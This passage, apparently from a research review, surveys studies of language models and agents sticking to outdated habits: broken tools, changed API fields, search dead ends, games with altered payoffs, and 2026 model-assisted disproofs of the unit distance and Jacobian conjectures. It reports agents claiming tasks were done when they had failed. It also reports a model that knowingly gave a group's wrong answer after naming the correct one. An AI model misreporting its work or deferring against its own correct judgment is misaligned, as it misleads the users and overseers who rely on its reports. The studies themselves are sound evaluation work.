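Wang and colleagues tested whether a long history lowers scores merely by being long. They used a different set of items, in which a model may wrongly apply the rules of an earlier task to a new one. For example, the earlier task requires a strict XML template, and the user then asks for a single number. On the items they checked, the score was 92% with no history, 94% with a harmless history and 31% with the misleading one, so length was evidently not the problem there. They also wrote a prompt warning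 the model about such traps, which raised Gemini's overall score with one memory system by 14.9 points, roughly to its level with no memory.

### Tools that stop working

Psychologists often study how people switch between rules with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. People sort cards by colour, shape or number, and work out the current rule from being told "right" or "wrong". The rule then changes without warning. Results for language models conflict. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that models adapted poorly and did no better the longer a rule had been in force, while *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) cites earlier work that reported models were more flexible than people.

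Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, adapted the card test to a more realistic task for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Each agent had to schedule meetings and could use any of fifteen tools, in three groups (A, B and C), to look for a free slot. The tools took the same inputs and did the same job, but only one group worked at a time. The others returned a failure message with no explanation, and the tools' names and descriptions didn't show which group was working.

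Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then copied the session and continued it in three ways: A started working again, C started working for the first time, or B kept working. The last is a no-shift control, which shows how often an agent would have failed anyway. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed over the following 25 turns, averaged over 16 runs. A task counted as complete if the agent called at least one working tool, gathered the other information it needed and took no forbidden action.

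| Model | B still works | Back to A | Change to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100 | 99 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94 | 75 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 74 | 39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 100 | 87 |

Gemini scored 39%, which would look like a 61-point loss without the control, but the change accounts for about 41 of those points. GPT-5.5 lost only 11 points. All four models had more trouble switching to a group that had never worked before than returning to A.

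In one extreme DeepSeek run, the agent began with the tools in group A and kept using them after B replaced A and again after C replaced B. When the user asked for a morning meeting, two tools from group A failed. The agent wrote "All failed" in its reasoning, then proposed an afternoon slot taken from a time-zone tool. It did much the same for the rest of that stretch, changing only the names and the date.

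#### Rigid agents and agents that hedge

Ye measured rigidity by how often an agent called the same combination of tool groups on every turn between one change and the next. This single-routine rate was about two-thirds for MiMo and Gemini, 50% for DeepSeek and 9% for GPT-5.5. A high rate isn't always bad, because an agent that finds the working tool group and stays with it also has a single routine.

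Not every failure is fixation either, since an agent can be stuck on B only if it had already settled on B. DeepSeek had done so in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10. When these runs later missed the working group C, DeepSeek went back to B in 100% of cases and Gemini in 93%, as expected under fixation. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs and mostly failed to find a good routine.

The main score, set-shifting accuracy, needs similar care. For each stretch after a change, Ye took the share of slot-finding calls that went to the working group, s, and multiplied the shares together:

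Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ

An agent that always calls the working group and one other has a share of 0.5, and after three stretches its score is 0.125, even if it completes every task. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.14, mainly because it hedged this way.

#### The adaptive prompt

Ye then added an instruction for the agent to reuse the tool that had last succeeded, switch groups as soon as that tool failed, and avoid mixing groups in one turn. The table shows the effect on the score and the percentage of turns in which the agent missed the working group altogether when that group was new.

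| Model | Score before | Score after | Missed new group before | Missed new group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61 | 52 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34 | 44 |

Much of GPT-5.5's large jump comes from obeying the ban on mixing groups, so the misses are more informative. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek stopped missing the new group entirely, so they could already switch and only needed to be told how. The prompt barely helped the two weaker models. It also states the best strategy, unlike Luchins's "Don't be blind", so it tests whether a model can follow a switching rule more than whether it would think of one.

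A clearer error message helped less. In four or five extra runs per model, the failed tools reported that they were temporarily unavailable, and neither GPT-5.5 nor DeepSeek scored noticeably better. With so few runs, a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

### Tools that change without an error

An agent in Ye's test learns that a tool has failed. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed that warning in *Experience Rot*. They built a small calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for invitees is named "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other.

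An agent first schedules an event successfully using the field "attendees". The service then changes to the other version, and the tool definition, which lists the fields for the agent, now has "guests" instead. When the agent is asked to schedule another event, it writes "attendees" again. The service accepts the request but ignores the unrecognised field, so it stores an event with no participants. The agent tells the user that the event is scheduled.

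Xu and colleagues compared three groups of agents on the same final tasks. One group had done no earlier task, one had done a task on the current version, and one had done a task on the other version. The earlier task counted only if the agent had completed it correctly. They tested six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, none of which is among the strongest of late 2026. The table gives the percentage of final tasks that succeeded, grouped by what had changed and where an agent could find out about the change.

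| What changed | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a number, not explained anywhere | 63 | 100 | 23 |
| Meaning of a number, explained in the documentation | 88 | 100 | 42 |
| Field or value, given only in the documentation | 100 | 100 | 26 |
| Field or value, shown in the tool definition | 100 | 100 | 49 |

The first row is not the best evidence of fixation, although it is the most striking because outdated experience was so much worse than none. In those tasks, the meaning of a number changed; for example, a priority scale from 1 to 4 was reversed. The user had explained the old meaning in the earlier request, and the documentation gave only the permitted range, so an agent had no reason to doubt the explanation and could have discovered the change only by looking at what the service had stored. Agents without experience guessed, and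 their 63% depended on how often the service happened to match their guess.

The last row is more convincing. The agents could see the new field, and all the inexperienced ones succeeded, but about half of the experienced ones failed. One agent using GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that a field had disappeared from the definition and kept using it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

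#### Agents stop looking things up

Experience seems to cause harm by making agents stop checking. When only the documentation gave the field names, every inexperienced agent searched it before making a change. At most 6% of experienced agents did so in any condition, whether or not their experience was still valid. They also referred to the earlier task about equally often in both cases, so their reasoning gave no sign of whether the experience still applied.

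*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found a similar decline in a more realistic setting. On a software repair benchmark, agents that carried earlier experience in their context searched and displayed fewer of the project's files. Avoiding repeated work is much of the point of having experience, but skipping a search is a mistake when the information has changed.

In the tests with complete documentation, 347 of the 348 failed runs with outdated experience ended with the agent reporting that the task was done. These reports were false but not necessarily dishonest, because the service had replied that it accepted the request. Agents that checked the stored result usually recovered. Among runs that made the old call when the tool definition listed the current fields, whether or not it revealed the change, 94 of the 97 that read back the result succeeded, compared with one of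 the 184 that didn't. Qwen3.8-Flash used the old form in its first attempt in 88% of runs, but it read back every result and succeeded every time. MiniMax-M3 had much the same habit but never read back a result, and it succeeded in 5% of runs.

More practice lowered the success rate, as Crooks and McNeil had found with people. With outdated experience, it fell from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten.

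The problem also persisted when the agent moved to a new session with only a memory file, retrieved notes or a saved script. Outdated experience then lowered performance by 20 to 30 percentage points, compared with 53 when the earlier task was still in the conversation. Starting over with an empty memory would remove the habit, which is why retries can change a red-team score. But the final tasks here depended on details from the earlier one, such as who sat on a review panel, and agents without any memory completed only 3% to 10% of them.

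#### Which remedies worked

Xu and colleagues tried several additions to the final task. The table gives the percentage of tasks that succeeded with outdated experience. A dash means they didn't report that combination.

| Addition | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 23 |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50 | – |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation first | 29 | – |
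| The same instruction next to the request | 99 | 25 |
| Instruction to check the stored result | 91 | 69 |

The notice that the service had been updated is the nearest equivalent of Luchins's warning, and it hardly helped. The instruction in the system prompt, the standing text at the start of a session, lowered the success rate. Agents followed it in 98% of the earlier tasks but only 4% of the final ones, apparently treating the matter as settled. The same sentence made every agent search when it was placed next to the final request, but searching didn't help if the documentation lacked the answer.

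The instruction to check the result was the only one that helped in both settings. However, with complete documentation, agents given this instruction made 6.5 calls to the model per task, compared with 2.9 for an agent whose experience was valid. They still made the old call first, so the instruction didn't stop the fixation, but it led them to notice and correct the mistake.

#### Why hand-written histories hide the effect

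Many studies of agent memory save effort by writing the agent's history for it. To test whether this matters, Xu and colleagues wrote a history in which the agent made the right call on an earlier task, read back the stored event and confirmed it. With this history, agents succeeded on 88% of the final tasks after a change, compared with 46% when they had done the earlier task themselves. Success fell to 58% when the researchers removed the read-back step from the written history.

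The agents had copied the check along with the call. After the written history with a check, 84% read back their own result, compared with 30% after their own earlier work. A researcher who writes a tidy history may give the agent a habit of checking that it wouldn't have developed alone, and then conclude that outdated experience does little damage. In this case, the researcher would have measured the damage as 11 percentage points instead of 54.

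### Dead ends in a search

The habits described so far began with a method that worked. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) studied what happens after a series of failures. They invented small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that no model could know the answers from training. One question asks which organisation the curator of the "Norwick Trials" founded. Four documents lead to the answer, while another trail leads through the organising committee to an unrelated company.

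Some agents started with a record of ten searches along the wrong trail. Others started with a record of ten unrelated searches in the same format and within 5% of the same length, so that a long context alone could not explain a difference between the groups. Every agent could then make 12 calls to search or open documents. Xiao and Yu counted an agent as having switched if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive trail.

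For Qwen3-Next, a model with 80 billion parameters, the switching rate was 100% with no history, 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead end. The dead end itself therefore lowered the rate by 63.5 points. The drop was much smaller in seven other models, including Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, which switched 3.6 to 17.4 points less often after the dead end than after the neutral history. MiniMax M2.5 showed no drop. Opus 5, with a drop of 15 points, still switched in 85% of its runs.

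People sometimes persist with a failing project because they have already invested in it, which psychologists call the sunk-cost effect. If this effect explained the models' persistence, they should persist more with their own work than with someone else's. Xiao and Yu presented the same ten steps either as the agent's own work or as notes from a previous assistant, and found no reliable difference in persistence for any model. Some of the persistence could instead be obedience, because the dead-end history ended with a request to continue "from where you left off".

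The histories were also fabricated, which might matter in light of Experience Rot. In an exploratory version, the agents did the early work themselves while the search tool steered their first five searches towards the wrong trail. Opus 5 nearly always went on to make an unsteered search, and switched in 85% of the runs where it did. Qwen3-Next made one in only 25 of 200 runs, but switched in 24 of those. Its low overall rate of 12% is therefore mostly due to giving up or answering early, and doesn't measure how strongly it fixated on the wrong trail.

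### Broken methods and overlooked shortcuts

The session experiments mostly resemble extinction problems, where the old method fails, so they show little about whether models overlook a shortcut while the old method still works. Ye's tools return a failure, much as the water-jar formula visibly gives the wrong amount. The agent in Experience Rot doesn't check whether its method worked, which is a different error from overlooking a shorter solution. Xiao and Yu's dead ends never worked at all, so they are further from the Einstellung effect.

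A model could abandon a broken method at once and still miss shortcuts, as Crooks and McNeil's group with ten practice problems did, or it could do the reverse. An easy test would be to teach the model a long method through several solved problems, give it a problem that a shorter method also solves, ask for the shortest solution, and compare its answer with one from a fresh session. The difference matters because using a broken method eventually shows up in the results, whereas a model that misses a shortcut still gives a correct answer, so nobody has a reason to look further.

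Similar behaviour could also have different causes in people and models. Xu and colleagues mention the Einstellung effect as a human parallel, but "make no claim about a shared mechanism", and say that they have not established why agents stop checking. Their results are consistent with agents simply imitating whatever is in the context, including a careful check when there is one. Such imitation would be enough to produce outdated calls without anything like the effort-saving that Shulman proposed for people.

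### Models that recognise the experiment

A direct water-jar test would also be hard to interpret, because models' training data probably includes descriptions of Luchins's experiments. A model that recognises the puzzle might use the long formula because participants are expected to, or it might look for the short solution because the trick appears in its training data. Either result would be weak evidence about habits formed during the session.

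Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, measured how much this can matter by rerunning several classic experiments, though not Luchins's. In one, Solomon Asch had people match the lengths of lines after they heard others unanimously give a wrong answer, and about a third of their answers followed the group. Bose gave models a text version in which five scripted participants answered wrongly first. Some prompts named the Asch experiment, and others described an ordinary group task. Another version replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols to make the task less like the textbook experiment.

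With the ordinary description, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group. When the prompt named the experiment, the model followed the group in 83.3% of trials with lines and 39.2% with invented symbols. In some of these answers it identified the correct line and then wrote that it was following the group. Two Llama models hardly conformed under either description. But when the prompt named the experiment and also told Llama 3.3 70B to value group harmony, the model conformed in 46.2% of trials with lines and 3.8% with symbols, which suggests that it was drawing on the familiar version.

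On gpt-oss-120B, naming the experiment also produced a framing effect, in which a choice depends on whether the options are described as gains or losses. This effect was larger with invented content than with the textbook scenario. The sunk-cost effect was practically zero throughout, which is consistent with the search agents behaving the same regardless of whose work they were continuing.

Naming an experiment may work as an instruction to produce its famous result, so Bose has not shown that models recognise unnamed experiments. Most of the tests also used a single model. Still, the tests give good reason to disguise a water-jar test, for instance by replacing the jars with invented operations, and to leave psychological terms out of the prompt.

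The experiments with agents are less exposed to this problem because scheduling a meeting doesn't resemble a textbook puzzle. Ye searched the agents' written reasoning for references to a test, benchmark or experiment and found none in 35,095 passages from DeepSeek and 37 in 44,240 from MiMo. A model could suspect a test without writing it down, but this would have to happen often to explain the results.

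## Strategic games with changed payoffs

In game theory, a game is a situation where each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as their own. Researchers use games to test whether language models can reason about an opponent, but the best-known games make poor tests because textbooks explain how to play them. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They do better if both cooperate than if both defect, yet each scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. A model that defects may have worked this out from the payoffs, or it may have recalled the standard answer.

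Changing a game's payoffs can show whether a model is recalling a familiar answer or calculating a new one, much as changing a detail does in riddles and diagnoses. An advantage of games over riddles is that the experimenter can calculate the best choice, at least for a player who cares only about their own points.

### An ultimatum game in which rejection pays

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to share 100 points with a responder. If the responder rejects the offer, neither player gets anything. Accepting always earns the responder more points, but people often reject offers below about a third of the total.

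In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) changed this game as part of a set of tests called SILICA. The responder now gets a fixed 40 points for rejecting, so it should reject any offer below 40 and accept any offer above 40. At exactly 40, the choice makes no difference. A model that applied the human threshold from memory would choose correctly for most offers, but not for 33 and 37.

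| Offer | Choice from the remembered threshold | Choice from the new payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Reject | Reject |
| 33 | Accept | Reject |
| 37 | Accept | Reject |
| 45 | Accept | Accept |

At first, each model played both roles. Seven of the nine never made an offer between 30 and 40, so they never faced one. Bin Tareaf therefore presented the models with nine fixed offers from 10 to 50, twenty times each, under both the old and the new payoffs.

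Of the twelve models, only R1-Distill set its threshold correctly. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. It was also the only one with reasoning training.

The other models failed in different ways. Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the ordinary game. With the new payoffs, it rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. Qwen3-8B accepted all 540 offers, including 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40. Phi-3 and Llama 3.1 rejected offers too rarely and unsystematically to have a threshold. Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2 rejected almost everything, even in the ordinary game, where accepting always earns more.

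Four models changed the highest offer they rejected, but not to the correct value, according to Bin Tareaf. It rose from 25 to 33 for Qwen3-14B and from 33 to 40 for Qwen2.5-7B. It fell from 33 to 10 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 50 to 45 for Mistral, even though rejecting had become more attractive. Qwen2.5-7B should also count as correct if its choices were consistent, because a player loses nothing by rejecting an offer of 40.

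Only Qwen3-32B's choices look like recall of the human threshold, and even they have another possible explanation. If the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection, accepting 33 leaves the responder 7 points worse off than rejecting but gives the proposer 67, so a model that gave some weight to the other player's points might accept. It's also strange that a remembered threshold would appear in the altered game but not in the ordinary one, where it belongs. Most of the other failures look more like inattention to the payoffs than fixation.

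A modified repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a clearer sign of recall. Bin Tareaf made cooperation the better choice in every round, whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected 32% of the time in the tenth and final round. Defecting at the end is common among people playing the ordinary game, because the other player can no longer retaliate.

The evidence that reasoning helps comes from one small model. Bin Tareaf kept the Qwen3 models' optional reasoning mode off throughout, so it is not yet known whether they would set better thresholds with it on.

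### Payoff tables without names

In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed the names and stories from games. They generated random payoff tables for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and asked a model for a Nash equilibrium. This is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. A strategy can be mixed, meaning the player chooses each action with a certain probability.

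They scored the answers by exploitability, the total that the two players could gain if each switched to their best reply. Let A be the table of the row player's payoffs, and let p and q be the probabilities with which the row and column players choose their actions. Then:

Exploitability = max(Aq) − min(pᵀA)

The first term is the most the row player could get against q. The second is what the row player would get from p against the column player's best reply. At an equilibrium, the two are equal and exploitability is zero.

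Matching pennies shows how a remembered answer can fail this test. Two players each show heads or tails, and the row player wins 1 point if they match and loses 1 if they don't. In equilibrium, both show heads half of the time. Suppose that a match on heads now pays 3:

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row shows heads | 3 | −1 |
| Row shows tails | −1 | 1 |

If a model still answers 50–50 for both players, the row player could get (3 − 1)/2 = 1 by always showing heads. The column player could hold the row player to (−1 + 1)/2 = 0 by always showing tails. Exploitability is therefore 1 − 0 = 1. Nie and colleagues divide this by twice the range of the payoffs, here 2 × 4 = 8, which gives 0.125. They count an answer as successful only if the result is below 0.10, so 50–50 fails. In the new equilibrium, each player shows heads one-third of the time.

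The model, Qwen3.5-9B, did well on familiar named games but succeeded on only 34% of the anonymous 2×2 games, 18% of the 3×3 games and 2% of the 5×5 games. These figures are generous because they count the best of four attempts at each game. Adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered success on the 2×2 games from 34% to 10%. Nie and colleagues suggest that the examples led the model to match a template instead of calculating, which would be a session habit. If they are right, the wrong answers should resemble the examples, but they don't report whether this happened.

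Always choosing the single action with the best worst case would have solved 72% of the 2×2 games, and always answering 50–50 would have solved 18%. Most of these games therefore didn't require a mixed strategy, but the model still failed most of them.

Some of these failures may have nothing to do with strategy. The model had to give both players' probabilities in a strict machine-readable format, and unreadable answers counted as failures. The larger Qwen3-32B gave valid output only 8% of the time and scored about 1%. Nie and colleagues rightly don't treat that score as a measure of its reasoning. After training on solved 2×2 and 3×3 games, Qwen3.5-9B solved every 2×2 test game and 61% of the 5×5 ones, but the training taught it the output format as well as the calculation.

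The experiment used one small base model and 50 games of each size. It shows that success on textbook games may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. It doesn't show fixation, because a random table has no familiar answer to distract the model, and the model may have been unable to calculate the right one.

### Fixed moves inserted by software

Unreadable answers can also make a model seem to have a rigid strategy. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found this in their own data from 1,855 games, first reported in March 2026. They had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens. Some reasoning models reached the limit before giving an answer, and the software that read the replies silently replaced the missing move with a fixed one. The table shows the effect on Kimi K2.

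| Game | Move recorded for an empty reply | Share of Kimi K2's moves affected |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffing game | Claim of 1 and a challenge threshold of 5 | 99.5% |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Defection | 78% |
| Auction | The equilibrium bid | 88.8% |

Kimi K2 therefore seemed never to bluff, usually to defect and nearly always to bid perfectly, when in most cases it had not answered at all. The same problem affected 86% of GPT-5-mini's moves in the bluffing game. Players in that game were not allowed to claim less than their secret number, so a long series of claims of 1 should have looked suspicious.

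The inserted moves distorted the other models' results too. Easy wins against silent opponents raised their ratings in the bluffing game by 43 to 176 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% among valid replies, but the inserted moves made it appear to fall to 76%. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew Kimi K2's whole strategic profile and their main finding, a trade-off between two kinds of strategic skill.

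A corrected test of three wordings measured how often models bluffed when their secret number was low enough to make bluffing worthwhile. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time under the original wording and 65% to 67% under the other two. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near 59% under all three. A researcher who used only the original wording might have concluded that GPT-4o-mini had a fixed habit of honesty.

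### Opponents that change

A fixed way of playing becomes a weakness when the opponent changes, but the evidence on how well models adapt is thin. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GPT-4 never cooperated again with an opponent that defected once and cooperated in every later round. This result is consistent with either rigid retaliation or sensible exploitation, because a player who expects the other to cooperate regardless earns the most by defecting every time.

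*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) tested models and people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which opponents switched strategy partway through. According to its results table, the models took 3.7 rounds to recover and people took 5.4. But only ten people took part, the paper doesn't name the models, and its introduction contradicts the table by saying that models adapted more slowly than people. Ye's experiment with changing tools is better evidence on adaptation, even though it doesn't involve an opponent.

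Das, Dube and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, examined how a model comes to misjudge an opponent that keeps to one strategy. They had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, also distilled from DeepSeek-R1, play 250 games of 30 rounds, and after each sentence of its reasoning they measured which strategy it attributed to the opponent. One opponent played tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. In 94.6% of the rounds in which the model's final identification of this opponent was wrong, it had identified the strategy correctly earlier in the same reasoning.

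As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for an opponent that always defects, so it kept defecting. It also expressed less doubt as the game went on, whether or not it was right. This resembles fixation, but the prompt showed only the last ten rounds. After ten mutual defections, the two strategies look identical. The model could tell them apart only by cooperating once and seeing how the opponent responded, so its mistake was partly a failure to experiment.

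### Beliefs that do not guide the choice

Some models correctly predict another player's move but then fail to use the prediction. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early example in which GPT-4 played a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different options. People often take turns between the two options. GPT-4 could predict this pattern when asked, but it chose its own preferred option in every round. The researchers then tried a prompt that made it predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

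In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) measured how much such failures reduce a model's payoff. They had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play repeated 2×2 games and trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to estimate the opponent's strategy from each model's internal activity. The best reply to this estimate would have earned a higher payoff than the model's own choice in about 95% of games. Llama achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play.

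The probe may exaggerate how accurately the models represented the opponent's strategy. Another simple predictor, trained directly on the game history, was nearly as accurate, so the probe may mostly have been detecting how often the opponent had chosen each action. The beliefs the models stated when asked are better evidence, and they showed the same pattern. However, the prompt told the models to answer with only a single letter, so they could not reason in writing from belief to action. Adding the decoded beliefs to the prompt changed the models' choices but did not reliably raise their payoffs.

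Models sometimes misplay a changed game even when they reason in writing first. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six models a version of matching pennies that raised one of the row player's prizes and left the column player's prizes alone. In equilibrium, the row player should still choose each action half of the time, because any other mix would let the column player profit. With the prize at its highest and reasoning on, the models chose the action with the bigger prize in 95% to 99.7% of replies, and 96% of people had done the same in an earlier experiment. The models responded to the changed payoff rather than simply recalling the 50–50 answer, but an opponent could exploit their choices.

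Foster then read a sample of the replies. In all 48 from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and, in the column role, Claude Haiku 5.5, the model calculated the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. This is defensible in a single game, because both actions earn the same on average against an opponent in equilibrium. It becomes a disadvantage when an opponent can study many games by the same model.

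A random-number tool helped the models that used it. Claude Haiku 5.5 used it in nearly every decision and GPT-6 Luna used it in most. An opponent could no longer reliably profit from either model. Gemini 3.8 Flash used the tool in only 38% of decisions when the prize was highest. An opponent could still earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against Gemini and the three open-weight models.

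Averages can hide this predictability. When the row player's two prizes for matching were equal, Gemma 4, playing that role, chose the action listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first equally often, so overall Gemma 4 chose each one exactly half the time.

### Scores and frontier models

Most of these failures come from small or older models, and stronger ones can work out unfamiliar games. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) used a program to generate new card games with betting, so no model could have memorised the solutions. Models played against an equilibrium strategy in 27 games small enough to solve exactly. Five frontier models broke even, while the three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra made the best available choice 99.1% of the time.

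Qwen3.5-9B's 2% therefore doesn't show that frontier models only recall textbook answers. The result from Shadarevian and colleagues also has limits. Each match was a single deal with no memory of earlier ones, so it didn't test whether a model would notice a change in an opponent's habits. The models also tended to repeat the same answer instead of randomising, although in the solved games an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal from this against the strongest group.

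New games also can't reveal a trained habit of giving a particular answer, because they have no familiar answer for the model to repeat. A model could play them almost perfectly and still give the textbook reply to a well-known game with one altered payoff. Scores on well-known games in their original form may overstate how well a model would handle a changed version. Low scores need checking too, because a token limit, a strict format or the lack of a random-number tool can cause them. At a minimum, testers should keep the raw replies and count missing moves separately from chosen ones.

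Bin Tareaf states that the SILICA results do not establish how frontier models behave. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the ultimatum test on frontier models, although it would take only 360 short prompts per model (nine offers, twenty games per offer and two sets of payoffs).

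## Cases in which models found an unexpected approach

Despite the failures described so far, models sometimes go beyond familiar methods. In 2026, models disproved two famous conjectures, unproven statements that mathematicians had spent decades trying to prove. A single counterexample is enough to disprove a conjecture.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs if neighbouring points are one unit apart, but Erdős got more by using a longer distance in the grid as the unit. For example, in a grid with whole-number coordinates, two points are √65 apart if they differ by 1 in one direction and 8 in the other, because 1² + 8² = 65, or by 4 and 7, because 4² + 7² = 65. A point well inside the grid has 16 others at this distance. Shrinking the grid by a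 factor of √65 puts all of these pairs exactly one unit apart.

Larger numbers can be sums of two squares in more ways, but the maximum number of ways grows slowly. Erdős's method gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. For arbitrarily large n, some arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

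#### What people had tried

OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof, and nine of them published a simpler version with their comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They mostly agree that people had expected Erdős to be right. Thomas Bloom thinks most of the effort went into proving the conjecture. Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but it had never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

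Even someone looking for a counterexample had a good reason to give up early. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. These belong to a number field, a system made by adding the roots of a polynomial to the ordinary fractions. A field's degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its numbers, which here is two. The natural way to generalise the grid is to choose another field and take more and more points from it. Sawin explains that this gives the same result as Erdős's grid for every field, so nothing suggests that other fields are worth exploring.

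The model instead kept the size limit on the points fixed and used a sequence of fields of higher and higher degree. In the simplified proof, a field of degree 2f gives at most A^f points and at least ½B^f pairs, where A and B don't depend on f and B is larger than A. The number of pairs is therefore at least

½ × n^(log B / log A)

and the exponent is above 1. If A were 100 and B were 110, it would be about 1.02. The difficulty is to find fields that keep B larger than A as the degree grows, and the model did this with constructions that number theorists already knew.

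Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He had also thought of letting the degree increase, but calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. The model was more persistent. Arul Shankar read its reasoning and found that the model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample, moving quickly through many ideas until it reached the crucial one. The reasoning also contains unusually direct evidence of reframing. At one point, the model wrote that the enormous degree of some examples might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

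#### Was the approach new?

Shankar credits the model with original and ingenious ideas, while Bloom describes the construction as a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. These views are compatible, because the model applied known tools where others had not managed to. Reframing doesn't require new tools. For example, the short solution to Luchins's critical problem, A − C, uses the same jars and pouring as the long one.

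The case is weaker evidence that models are more flexible than mathematicians. Daniel Litt suggests that people may have anchored on a wrong belief or an unhelpful approach, but also that the solution may have needed ideas from an unfamiliar field. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if a group with the right expertise had been asked a month earlier to find a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. If she is right, the main obstacle was that nobody had a reason to bring those people together.

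The model also missed some shortcuts. It used many prime numbers where one would do, as Sawin noticed after reading the proof, and it chose a slightly more awkward sequence of fields than necessary. Like a long answer to a critical problem, these choices are weak evidence of fixation, since the proof was valid and a shorter one was not the goal.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a point, such as (x, y, z), and calculates each coordinate of a new point using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or squeezes space around each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, one can undo the map in a small region around that point. In 1939, the mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller raised the question behind the Jacobian conjecture, which held that a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere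 must have a polynomial inverse, a second polynomial map that undoes the first one completely.

On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It sends (x, y, z) to (u, v, w), where:

- u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, for example, w = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to all three points. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though the two-dimensional version remains open. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz,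 2026) confirmed the result with a program that checks proofs.

#### Why nobody had found it

Many people had tried to prove the Jacobian conjecture. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes that the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner both claimed proofs that contained subtle errors. But expert opinion was more divided than on the unit distance problem, since several specialists had suggested that it might be true in two dimensions and false in general.

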